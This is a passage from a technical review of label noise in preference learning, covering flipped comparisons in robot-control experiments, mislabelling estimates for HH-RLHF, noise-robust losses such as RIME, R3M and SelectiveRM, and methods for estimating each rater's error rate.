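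Reward errors also build up during training. The robot chooses actions by their estimated long-run value, which adds up predicted rewards over many steps. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average reward error of δ per step can shift this estimate by up to δ/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, or 100δ with their d of 0.99. These errors affect the robot's actions, which then produce the clips for the next comparisons. When 30% of answers were flipped, Cheng and colleagues saw PEBBLE's performance fall sharply once learning from comparisons began, and the robot lost what it had gained from exploring.

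### Flips and low sensitivity

Unlike the Mistake rater, the Stoc rater makes more errors when the two clips' total rewards are closer. In the walking tasks, each time step earns between 0 and 1. If two 50-step clips average 0.5 and 0.6 per step, their totals differ by 5, and the Stoc rater gets 0.7% of such pairs wrong. If the averages are 0.50 and 0.51, the totals differ by 0.5, and it gets 38% wrong. The Mistake rater gets 10% wrong in both cases, so it makes more errors than the Stoc rater on the easy pairs and implausibly few on the close ones, where people would struggle.

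The Stoc rater's error rate changes during training. It is high at the start, when a robot that can't walk earns little reward in any clip, and falls as the clips' rewards begin to differ. Lee and colleagues didn't match the number of errors between the two raters, so their graphs can't show which kind of error does more damage.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a matched comparison. It used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as raters while an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. The smallest model got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, mostly on pairs of similar images, yet the agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate. This fits the idea that errors on close pairs do little harm, since the model still labelled most of the obvious pairs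 correctly. But labels from a larger model, which got 7% wrong, led to a worse return than random flips at that rate (−158 against −22), and the larger models had only one run each.

### How RIME discards flipped answers

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE to detect flipped answers. The filter relies on the finding that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model has learned the pattern in the correct answers but has not yet memorised the flips, a high loss suggests a flip. Cheng and colleagues show that if every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ, a flipped answer has a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −log ρ + ρ/2. For ρ = 0.1, correct answers stay below 0.1 and flipped ones are above 2.35, so they are easy to separate.

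When the model predicts a reward gap near zero, either answer has a loss of about 0.69, so no loss threshold can separate correct answers from flipped ones. RIME can therefore detect flips on easy comparisons but not the errors of a rater with low sensitivity.

In each round of training, RIME treats an answer in one of three ways:

- If the loss is below a lower threshold, the answer goes into training unchanged.
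- If the loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the answer a chance of less than one in 1,000, RIME reverses it and trains on the reversed version.
- If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the answer out.

The lower threshold is −log ρ + ρ/2 plus a margin, where ρ is now the largest loss among the answers used in the previous round. The margin is proportional to the spread of the losses and shrinks over time, so the filter is lenient at first, when the model has had little training and the robot's behaviour is changing quickly.

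By the end of training, the threshold had settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. An answer that contradicts a predicted gap of g has a loss of log(1 + e^g), so these thresholds correspond to gaps of 0.5 and 0.04. By then, RIME was discarding almost every answer on Button Press that contradicted its own model's predictions. Under the much milder 2017 formula, an answer that contradicts a gap of 1 keeps over four fifths of its usual influence.

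Such a strict filter works only if the model is mostly right by the time the filter tightens. A model that is confidently wrong will discard the answers that could correct it, and may even reverse them. To give the model a better start, Cheng and colleagues train it during the exploration phase to predict the robot's bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This seems to help a good deal. On Walker, with 1,000 comparisons and 30% flips, the return was 431 with neither component, 483 with the better start alone, 457 with the filter alone, and 741 with both.

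With 10% or 20% of answers flipped, RIME beats PEBBLE on all four tasks in the table. At 30%, it falls behind PEBBLE on Quadruped and Hammer. In their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by doubling the number of comparisons once the flip rate reaches 20%, and quadrupling it for Hammer at 30%. With twice as many comparisons and 30% flips, RIME scores 301 on Quadruped against PEBBLE's 165, and 80% on Button Press against 22%.

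RIME breaks down at higher flip rates. It scored 164 on Walker with 45% of answers flipped, and between 145 and 217 with half flipped, when the answers contained no information. PEBBLE's score of 230 with 30% flipped is only slightly above that range.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the test with uniform flips and confirmed part of the result. RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on Quadruped and three arm tasks at flip rates up to 30%, but the two were about level on Walker and on Cheetah, a running task. For Walker with 1,000 comparisons and 30% flips, the paper reports 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE, whereas Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. RIME's drop is too large to be explained by variation between runs, so some difference in the set-up is probably responsible.

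*TREND* (2025) achieved success rates above 80% on three robot arm tasks with 40% of answers flipped. It trains three reward models, each selecting low-loss answers to train the others. It also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task, which contain no flips. Given the same demonstrations, RIME and PEBBLE reached about half of TREND's success rate on average or failed completely, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result.

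Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both found that label smoothing, which trains the model towards 95% certainty instead of 100%, hardly helps against flips. Lee and colleagues describe it as following Christiano and colleagues, but the formula Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 is a different correction. Smoothing keeps predicted gaps below 2.9 but barely discounts surprising answers. An answer that contradicts a gap of 5 has a gradient of 0.94 under smoothing, compared with 0.11 under the 2017 formula. The mean absolute error, a loss that does discount surprising answers, raised PEBBLE's success on Button Press from 22% to 71% when 30% of answers were flipped, though it made little difference on Walker. Neither paper tests the 2017 formula, so smoothing's poor results are not evidence against it.

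### What a simulated flip rate leaves out

The experimenters in these studies knew the flip rate and used it. Cheng and colleagues chose the number of comparisons based on the rate and examined RIME's settings on Walker with 30% flips. A developer with human raters would have to estimate the rate first.

The flips are also independent and equally likely on every pair, which suits a filter that detects isolated unexpected answers. When the 2026 study placed the same number of flips on the pairs where the reward model was least certain, RIME's return on Cheetah at a 30% flip rate fell from 473 to 182. Errors can also be concentrated in particular raters. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated four raters, one of whom systematically gave reversed answers, PEBBLE's success rate dropped sharply. Real raters also make errors that follow patterns, so a high score with random flips is weak evidence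 of how well a method would work with people.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a small test with people, five students with no background in robotics. They told the students only that a one-legged robot was meant to learn backflips, then had them compare clips of it. With 100 comparisons, RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, and Cheng and colleagues call this an error rate.

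The students' 40% "error" rate can hardly be a rate of random flips. If it were, 100 comparisons would have carried at most as much information as three correct ones, which is too little to teach a robot to do backflips. In the simulations, RIME failed on Cheetah at this flip rate even with 10,000 comparisons. Most of the students' "errors" must have been on close pairs, or cases where the students cared about something the expert formula leaves out.

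Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, found about the same disagreement and drew the opposite conclusion. One person compared clips of a simulated drone flying loops and gave 1,000 usable answers in under five hours. Excluding ties, only 60.7% of these agreed with a hand-written reward, although the same person had written it. A controller trained on the answers flew the loops on a real drone. Merk and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement to the hand-written reward, which misses qualities such as smoothness and timing, and not to the annotator. That seems right for much of the disagreement, but with a single annotator they can't say how much came from slips.

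Some disagreement is too high for random error to explain. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human answers about a simulated robot hand contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, and treats this as noise. But a rater who answered by coin toss would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. At 60%, people were probably judging by some other standard, or something went wrong when the answers were recorded. The paper's follow-up test randomly flips answers about a four-legged robot, which can't reproduce either problem.

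Human answers may also change which method looks best. On Quadruped in B-Pref, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed worked better than choosing at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tried such selection methods on crowdsourced answers, and none beat random choice. The paper suggests that the crowd may have held different preferences, which its methods could not represent because they assume a single rater.

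## Label noise in language-model preference data and the losses that correct for it

Papers on language models also tend to treat unexpected human answers as errors. HH-RLHF is a public dataset in which people compared pairs of AI replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF samples may be mislabelled.

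This figure measures something other than the residual error rate λ. If it were λ, the lapse probability q would be 78%, meaning that raters would guess on 78% of comparisons and pick the better reply only 61% of the time even when the choice was obvious.

### How Cleanlab flags a label

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source program based on a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*. For data with the labels "chosen" and "rejected", it works roughly as follows:

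1. The user trains a classifier on part of the data and applies it to the rest, then repeats this with other parts until every sample has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label, Cleanlab takes the samples that carry it and averages the probability that the classifier gave to that label. This average becomes the label's threshold.
3. Cleanlab flags a sample labelled "rejected" if the classifier's probability for "chosen" reaches the threshold for "chosen", and vice versa.

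Northcutt and colleagues assume that every sample has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label. This is reasonable for photographs, where people are more likely to label a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but much less so for comparisons between two replies of nearly equal quality.

Suppose the classifier is 60% confident about every sample and is right 60% of the time. Each threshold is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Whenever a label contradicts the classifier, the classifier has given the other label a probability of 0.6, which is above the threshold. Cleanlab therefore flags 40% of the data even if no rater made a mistake, because the flagged share measures how hard the labels are to predict.

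Close comparisons are hard to predict even if raters never lapse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an attentive rater picks the worse reply with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%, when the reward gap is 0.5. Even with a lapse rate of λ = 0, a dataset of only such pairs would have about the same share of "wrong" labels as Pan and colleagues report for HH-RLHF.

The percentage also seems to refer to single replies rather than comparisons. HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 comparisons, but Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, nearly twice as many, and they train their reward models on one reply at a time. A decent reply may beat a poor one and lose to an excellent one. Both labels are then correct, but a classifier given only the decent reply can't predict which label that reply will get.

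Their figures for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels come from ratings of individual replies. It flagged 47.8% of SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, records preferences between replies. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random errors, its 355,456 labels together would carry no more information than about 500 correct ones.

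### Other estimates for the same dataset

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the judgements of eight reward models that score well on a public benchmark. All eight agreed with the human label on 37.1% of comparisons, and none did on 7.1%. The models were therefore unanimous on 44.2%, and the human label contradicted them on 16% of those. If the unanimous comparisons are mostly easy and the models are right about them, λ can't be much higher than 16%.

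The error rate is probably lower, because some of these contradictions are not mistakes. Yeh and colleagues had three people review 40 comparisons on which no reward model agreed with the label. Among the cases where most of the reviewers also rejected the label, 64% were clear mistakes. In one of these mistakes, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the rater preferred a reply that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In the rest, the question was a matter of taste, people applied different standards, or both replies were bad. Taking 64% of the 16% gives an error rate of about 10%, though the 64% comes from at most 40 cases.

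Eight reward models can also all make the same mistake. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog. All eight models scored the other reply, which recommended a dog bed and toys, higher. Yeh and colleagues also consider that reply clearly better, but the rater may have liked the joke.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, found that their method for correcting label noise treated 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF as outliers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, got the best results on this dataset when they assumed that 10% of labels were flipped.

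| Source | What the figure counts | Share of HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Labels that their method treats as outliers | 1.2% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Labels that contradict all eight reward models | 7.1% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Assumed flip rate that worked best | 10% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Labels that at least five of the eight models contradict | 25.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | Samples that Cleanlab flags | 39.0% |

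None of these figures measures λ directly. The 10% was the lowest of the four rates Chowdhury and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have worked better. The 1.2% depends on a setting the developer chooses. General estimates also vary. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%, for both human and AI annotators, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests assuming a rate between 5% and 20%.

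### Three corrections applied to one pair

If a developer does know λ, the literature describes three ways to use it. Let g be the inferred reward gap in favour of the reply the rater chose, and let ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) be the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

Lapse likelihood: −log[(1 − λ)σ(g) + λσ(−g)]

Label smoothing: (1 − λ)ℓ(g) + λℓ(−g)

Unbiased loss: [(1 − λ)ℓ(g) − λℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2λ)

The lapse likelihood comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017). Label smoothing trains the model as if each label were 95% one way and 5% the other. The unbiased loss comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who subtract the part of the loss that flipped labels are expected to contribute. Suppose the rater's intended answer has loss ℓ(g) and the opposite answer has loss ℓ(−g). With probability 1 − λ, the recorded answer is the intended one and the unbiased loss is [(1 − λ)ℓ(g) − λℓ(−g)]/(1 − 2λ). With probability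 λ, the answer is flipped, which swaps ℓ(g) and ℓ(−g) in the formula. On average, the ℓ(−g) terms cancel and ℓ(g) is multiplied by [(1 − λ)² − λ²]/(1 − 2λ) = 1, so the expected loss equals the loss on the intended answer.

All three corrections work for reward models and for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses τ log(π/π₀) as the reward of a reply, where π and π₀ are the reply's probabilities under the trained model and the original model.

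If raters with β = 1 and λ = 0.05 repeatedly judge a pair with a true gap of 2, they pick the better reply 84.3% of the time, compared with 88.1% if they never lapsed.

| Loss | Fitted chance of choosing the better reply | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| Label smoothing | 80.8% | 1.44 |
| Lapse likelihood | 88.1% before lapses | 2.00 |
| Unbiased loss | 88.1% | 2.00 |

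Label smoothing makes the result worse because the recorded answers already contain the raters' lapses, and smoothing mixes in another 5% of opposite answers, which gives 0.95 × 84.3% + 0.05 × 15.7% = 80.8%. Larger gaps shrink more, and a true gap of 5 comes out at 2.19. In the earlier example, the plain model wrongly ranked item Y above item X (3.54 against 2.82). Smoothing leaves the order wrong and increases the ratio between them, with Y at 3.15 and X at 2.19.

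A little algebra shows how smoothing and the unbiased loss pull in opposite directions. Since ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g, the formulas simplify to

Label smoothing: ℓ(g) + λg

Unbiased loss: ℓ(g) − gλ/(1 − 2λ)

Label smoothing penalizes confident agreement with the recorded label, whereas the unbiased loss adds a bonus for it. Raters' errors make the inferred reward gaps between responses too small, so the unbiased loss is the appropriate correction when the developer has plenty of labels.

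The lapse likelihood gives the right inferred gap, as the table shows, because it models exactly how the labels arose. Chowdhury and colleagues are right that it is biased too, but only in the sense that its average value on flipped labels differs from the plain loss on correct ones. With many labels per pair, the two methods have the same solution, and they also fail in the same way when the developer assumes the wrong λ.

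*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a range of λ wide enough to change the gap substantially. For the pair in the table, an assumed λ of 0.05 gives a gap of 2.00, 0.10 gives 2.56 and 0.15 gives 4.55. At 0.20 the gap grows without limit, because raters chose the better reply more than 80% of the time, the maximum that this λ allows.

Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, even with the right λ, the unbiased loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2λ)² times as many comparisons as plain DPO would need with correct labels. That is 23% more for λ = 0.05 and 25 times as many for λ = 0.4.

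### When each pair has only one label

Sun and colleagues point out that each reply usually appears in only one comparison. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the three corrections behave quite differently than they do in the example above.

With one label, the plain loss keeps falling as the gap in favour of the chosen reply grows, but the gradient that widens the gap shrinks from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. With the unbiased loss and λ = 0.05, this gradient never drops below about 0.056, so the gap keeps growing at a steady rate even if the label is wrong, and the loss has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded. In practice, the developer has to impose the bound by stopping early or penalising large weights.

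The unbiased loss does not discount surprising labels either. A label that contradicts a predicted gap of 5 has a gradient of 1.05, slightly more than the 0.99 of the plain loss and about ten times the 0.11 of the lapse likelihood. The correction relies on the many correct labels, each of which also gets a slightly larger gradient, to outweigh the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves faster in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, but argue that it still moves faster in the right direction on average.

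Label smoothing has a finite optimum here, at a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If one reply is always clearly better and the developer knows nothing else about the pair, a single label with a 5% error rate leaves a 95% chance that the chosen reply is the better one, so smoothing is a sensible way to express doubt about a single label. It is wrong for repeated labels because doubt about which reply is better should shrink as labels accumulate, but smoothing applies the same 5% each time.

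The limit is especially useful for DPO. If the gap for every training pair can grow indefinitely, the trained model can move arbitrarily far from the original despite the penalty τ. With smoothing, the gap stops growing at 2.94.

Real reward models fall between these two cases. When many pairs share a feature, such as a correct fact, the data in effect contain repeated judgements of that feature, and smoothing shrinks the reward the model assigns to it. When the model memorises something peculiar to one pair, smoothing limits the damage. Smoothing is therefore useful as protection against overconfidence, but developers can't rely on it to remove the effect of lapses on the reward.

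### Letting the error vary by example

A single λ is a crude summary of the many causes of label noise. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback. Some methods therefore estimate which labels are wrong.

Bukharin and colleagues call their method R3M. It adds a separate shift δ to the reward gap for each label, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(g + δ). With no restriction, the shifts could explain every label and the reward would be left with nothing to explain. R3M therefore adds a penalty of w|δ| to the loss, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. For any predicted gap, the best shift has a simple formula:

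δ = max[log(1/w − 1) − g, 0]

The shift is zero when the model gives the label a probability of at least 1 − w. Otherwise, it raises the probability to exactly 1 − w. The number of labels with a nonzero shift therefore depends on w as well as on the data, and falls to zero as w approaches 1, so the 1.2% for HH-RLHF is not an estimate of the lapse rate.

R3M caps each label's gradient on the reward at w. This limits the influence of surprising labels but never reduces it towards zero, whereas the lapse likelihood does. No single w can correct for a constant lapse rate at every gap. In the example with a true gap of 2, a w of 0.64 happens to give the correct estimate of 2.00. With the same w, a true gap of 5 is estimated as 3.23, which is better than the plain model's 2.82 but still far too small, and a true gap of 0.5 gets no correction.

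Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the reward as accurately as if there were no outliers. The proof requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the number of comparisons, but at a constant lapse rate the two grow in proportion. The proof also uses a penalty so high (equivalent to w = 1) that the best shift is zero for every label, which makes R3M the same as the plain Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem therefore shows that a few bad labels do little harm in a large dataset, but gives no reason to prefer R3M to the plain fit.

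Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods between places at the lowest total cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, treats the recorded labels as the goods and the reward model's predictions as the destinations. Moving the label of reply i to the prediction for reply j has a cost with two parts:

cost = squared distance between the two replies + mismatch between label i and prediction j

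The distance is between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's content. Moving a label carries a small penalty if the model predicts something similar for the same reply or for others like it. If a reply is labelled "bad" but the model predicts "good" for it and all similar replies, every possible move carries a large penalty.

Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the labels, but SelectiveRM moves only a share κ and leaves out those with the highest transport cost, so they have no effect on training. The reward model learns from the other labels, and the program then calculates a new transport plan from the model's updated predictions. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, so if Cleanlab flags 20% of the labels, the method would use the most consistent 80%. They acknowledge that this can fail if the wrong labels follow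 a consistent pattern.

### Gains on flipped labels and on untouched human data

The table below compares each method with the plain loss. Higher numbers are better, except for the three datasets in the last rows, where lower numbers are better.

| Method | Data | Labels flipped on purpose | Measure | Plain loss | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased loss | IMDb film reviews | 40% | Average reward | 0.88 | 0.99 |
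| Unbiased loss | HH-RLHF | None | Improvement over the starting model's win rate | 45.8% | 51.2% |
| R3M | HH-RLHF | None | Win rate against the starting model | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| R3M | Reddit summaries | None | Win rate against the starting model | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| SelectiveRM | HelpSteer | 20% | Mean squared error | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| SelectiveRM | UltraFeedback | 20% | Mean squared error | 0.120 | 0.107 |
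| SelectiveRM | PKU-SafeRLHF | 20% | Mean squared error | 0.089 | 0.057 |

Only the results for HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries come from unaltered human labels. In those tests, nobody knows which labels are wrong, and language models decided which outputs won.

In the film-review test, GPT-2 large had to write positive continuations of review openings. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. The unbiased loss, which used the known flip rate, did as well with 40% of labels flipped as plain DPO did with correct labels. Label smoothing scored 0.83, worse than plain DPO's 0.88. When they trained Llama-2-7b on HH-RLHF, smoothing again came last, with an improvement of 39.2%.

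How far each loss moves the model from the original could explain this ranking more simply than resistance to noise. In DPO a larger gap means a larger move, and the unbiased loss favours larger gaps than smoothing does. In the film-review test the raters' intended answers are always correct, so with 40% flips the expected loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 for plain DPO and 0.08 for smoothing, while the expected unbiased loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The average reward does not penalise distance from the original model, so plain DPO with a smaller τ might have closed some of the difference. Tuning τ separately for each loss would show how much.

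But step size can't explain everything. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the flipped film-review labels and then used reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing shrinks the gaps in this set-up too, yet it helped, perhaps because it kept the reward model from memorising flipped labels. Neither comparison included the lapse likelihood, so it hasn't been tested against its closest competitor in these experiments.

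R3M's gains on human data are modest. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge its answers to 800 prompts per task. R3M gained 4.3 and 4.4 percentage points on the two tasks, while the difference between two independent win rates at that sample size has a standard error of about 2.4 points. On the summaries, the trained model lost to the starting model 9.0% of the time with plain DPO and 11.1% with R3M, as calculated from a reported score that takes losses into account. R3M therefore produced more wins, more losses and fewer ties.

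Methods without any model of rater error came close to R3M on the dialogues. DPO with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a win rate of 61.9%, and SLiC-HF, which uses a different loss, reached 62.3%. The simplest approach to wrong labels is to train once, discard the comparisons that look doubtful under the first model, and train again. This slightly beat R3M on the summaries, with 62.6%, but reached only 55.1% on the dialogues, less than plain DPO. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped additional labels at random, R3M stayed ahead of DPO on both tasks.

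They also tested R3M on three simulated robots, with raters that made different kinds of error. One rater flipped only the comparisons with the largest true gaps in each batch, where lapses do the most harm. With 12.5% of labels flipped this way, a four-legged robot trained with the plain loss earned 75% of the return it could earn with the true reward, and R3M raised this to 82%. With 25% flipped, the figures were 21% and 26%. R3M helped more when the rater had low sensitivity, raising the return from 67% to 85% at half the usual β, although results varied a lot between runs. The smaller gains with flipped large-gap comparisons fit the formula for δ, since limiting the gradient protects only weakly against many errors on obvious comparisons.

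Cleaning the data before training is an alternative to changing the loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 cleaning methods, which use language models as judges, trained reward models or simple rules. Yeh and colleagues developed a cleaning method based on the causes of unreliability that their reviewers found. When they trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned version of HH-RLHF, in 77% of cases GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This figure includes ties, so it overstates how often cleaning improved the answers.

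SelectiveRM has the lowest mean squared error on all three test datasets, but its lead over the strongest of 15 other correction methods is small (0.063 against 0.066 on HelpSteer, for example). On HelpSteer, one of those methods has a lower mean absolute error (0.077 against 0.087). Pan and colleagues argue that real noise varies from one example to the next and that methods that assume a constant error rate don't account for this. But the flips they describe adding have a fixed probability for each label, so the experiments don't test whether SelectiveRM handles varying noise better. Language models trained with its rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF became somewhat safer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 74.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench safely, against 72.7% with the plain loss.

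Pan and colleagues chose these three datasets because Cleanlab had flagged few of their labels, so the original labels could serve as the truth. They did not test SelectiveRM on HH-RLHF. With κ set from Cleanlab's estimate, it would leave out 39% of that dataset's samples, many of which are probably honest answers to close comparisons. When the true reward gap between two replies is 0.5, for example, 62% of attentive raters choose one reply and 38% choose the other. If a filter removes the 38% as noise, the remaining labels all agree, and a reward model trained on them would treat a slight preference as a certainty.

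## Estimating each rater's error rate

Any correction for lapses needs a value of λ, and raters differ too much for one value to suit all of them. A developer who records which rater gave each answer can estimate λ for each rater by using questions with known answers, asking the same question twice, or comparing the rater's answers with those of others. These methods measure λ only on easy comparisons, because even attentive raters make mistakes on close ones.

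### Catch questions

The simplest estimate of λ is the share of catch questions that a rater gets wrong. If a rater answers 50 without a mistake, the estimate is 0. But a rater with a λ of 0.058 would have a 5% chance of a perfect score, since 0.942^50 = 0.05. At 95% confidence, λ could be as high as about 6%, and the lapse probability q as high as 12%. After a perfect score on n questions, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 questions with no mistakes to show that λ is below 1%. One mistake in 50 raises the limit to 9%.

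With fifty questions, a developer can identify the worst raters more reliably. Dismissing everyone who makes three or more mistakes would remove 89% of raters with λ = 0.10, but also 8% of those with λ = 0.02.

For language-model data, Liu, Cai and colleagues require a catch question to have a certain answer and to look like an ordinary question. They run a trained reward model over the unlabelled pairs, keep the pairs on which it is most confident, and suggest that human experts check the result. On the most confident tenth of the pairs, the reward model agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time in most of six datasets. The expert check is worthwhile because if the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, a rater with λ = 0.02 appears to have a λ of nearly 0.05.

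They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. It compared catch questions chosen this way with the kind common in surveys, which tells people to select the first option. Annotators who got every catch question right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger with the questions chosen by the reward model. This is partly to be expected, because an instruction to pick the first option tests only whether somebody is reading, while a real comparison also tests whether they can judge replies.

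A rater can also get a real comparison wrong without lapsing. Liu, Cai and colleagues offer one model with a separate λ for each rater and another in which raters differ in their sensitivity β instead. Scores on the catch questions cannot be used to tell which model is right, because a rater with a low β also gets some of them wrong unless the reward gaps are very large.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred catch questions. If annotators ignored the checks, the chance of misjudging an annotator would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But an annotator who gets a bonus for passing can work just hard enough to pass. The paper compares how well the company does in this case with how well it would do if it could observe effort directly, and proves that the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of catch questions.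 Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore still leaves 42% of the original shortfall.

### Asking the same question twice

When a rater with λ = 0.05 answers an easy comparison twice, the two answers differ if exactly one of them is wrong. This happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If d is the share of repeats on which the rater's answer changes, then

λ = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

and d = 0.095 gives back 0.05. Nobody needs to know the right answers. Each repeat also tests two answers, one of which would have been in the data anyway. Fifty repeats without a change limit λ to about 3%, half the limit after 50 correct catch questions.

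Repeating comparisons doesn't reveal mistakes that a rater makes consistently. A rater who has misread the instructions and always picks the longer reply never changes an answer, so their estimated λ is 0. The same is true of a rater who remembers the first answer and copies it. Swapping the positions of the two replies on the repeat does expose raters who always click on the left, because their answer changes every time.

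Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend repeats over checks by an expert. In their model an annotator is attentive with probability η, which equals 1 − q. An inattentive annotator gives the same answer twice half the time, and an attentive one does so with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ should be small. Together,

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With η = 0.90 and δ = 0, the answers differ on 5% of repeats instead of 9.5%. The formula assumes that the annotator is attentive for both answers or for neither. If attention can change between the two showings, δ has to account for lapses on the second one, and in this example it must be 0.10. A developer who saw 9.5% of answers change and assumed δ = 0 would estimate λ at 0.095, nearly twice the true value.

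Having an expert relabel some of an annotator's work raises a different problem, because even careful people disagree. Suppose a good annotator is always attentive, a poor one is attentive 80% of the time, and attentive people choose the more popular of two replies 70% of the time. The good annotator then chooses the popular reply on 70% of comparisons and the poor one on 66%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that for any test, the chance of passing the poor annotator plus the chance of failing the good one is at least ½e^(−nD), where n is the number of checks and D is the KL divergence between the two annotators' answer distributions, here 0.0037. It takes more than 430 checks to reduce this lower bound to 10%, or 55 if attentive people choose the popular reply 90% of the time.

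On three of four real datasets, they found that an expert would need to make 100 to 500 checks per annotator. The exception was a dataset in which most preferences are clear. They reason that if an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that could afford that many checks could have the experts label the data instead.

They also give lower bounds on the average error of any estimate of η. These are of the order of 1/(c√n) with n expert checks and 1/((1 − δ)√n) with n repeats. Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p and p_e are the chances that the annotator and the expert choose a given reply. If both chances are 70%, c is 0.16. With δ = 0.10, reaching the same bound would then take only about a thirtieth as many repeats as expert checks.

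That advantage depends on where the 70% comes from. If 70% of annotators firmly prefer one reply and 30% firmly prefer the other, they all repeat their own answers and δ is small. But if each annotator wavers, choosing the first reply 70% of the time, their answer changes on 42% of repeats. Then 1 − δ is 0.16, the same as c, and repeats are no better than the expert.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also ask how to use repeats to set annotators' pay. If pay rises in proportion to consistency instead of jumping at a pass mark, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of repeats. Their model assumes that annotators who want to save effort will guess, but they could instead pick the longer reply every time and earn the full bonus. Adding catch questions in which the longer reply is clearly worse would prevent this.

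### Working out error rates from agreement

With three or more raters, a developer can do without both the answer key and the repeats. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, derive error rates from how often each pair of raters agrees. Say that raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of easy comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 77%, and raters 2 and 3 on 74%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

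agreement₁₂ = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) + λ₁λ₂

which rearranges to

2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2λ₁)(1 − 2λ₂)

Write a₁ for 1 − 2λ₁, and likewise for the others. The three agreement rates become

a₁a₂ = 0.72, a₁a₃ = 0.54, a₂a₃ = 0.48

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves a₁² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. So a₁ is 0.9 and λ₁ is 5%. Then a₂ = 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which gives λ₂ = 10% and λ₃ = 20%. (The paper's summary of the method tells the user to count disagreements, but the formula needs agreements.)

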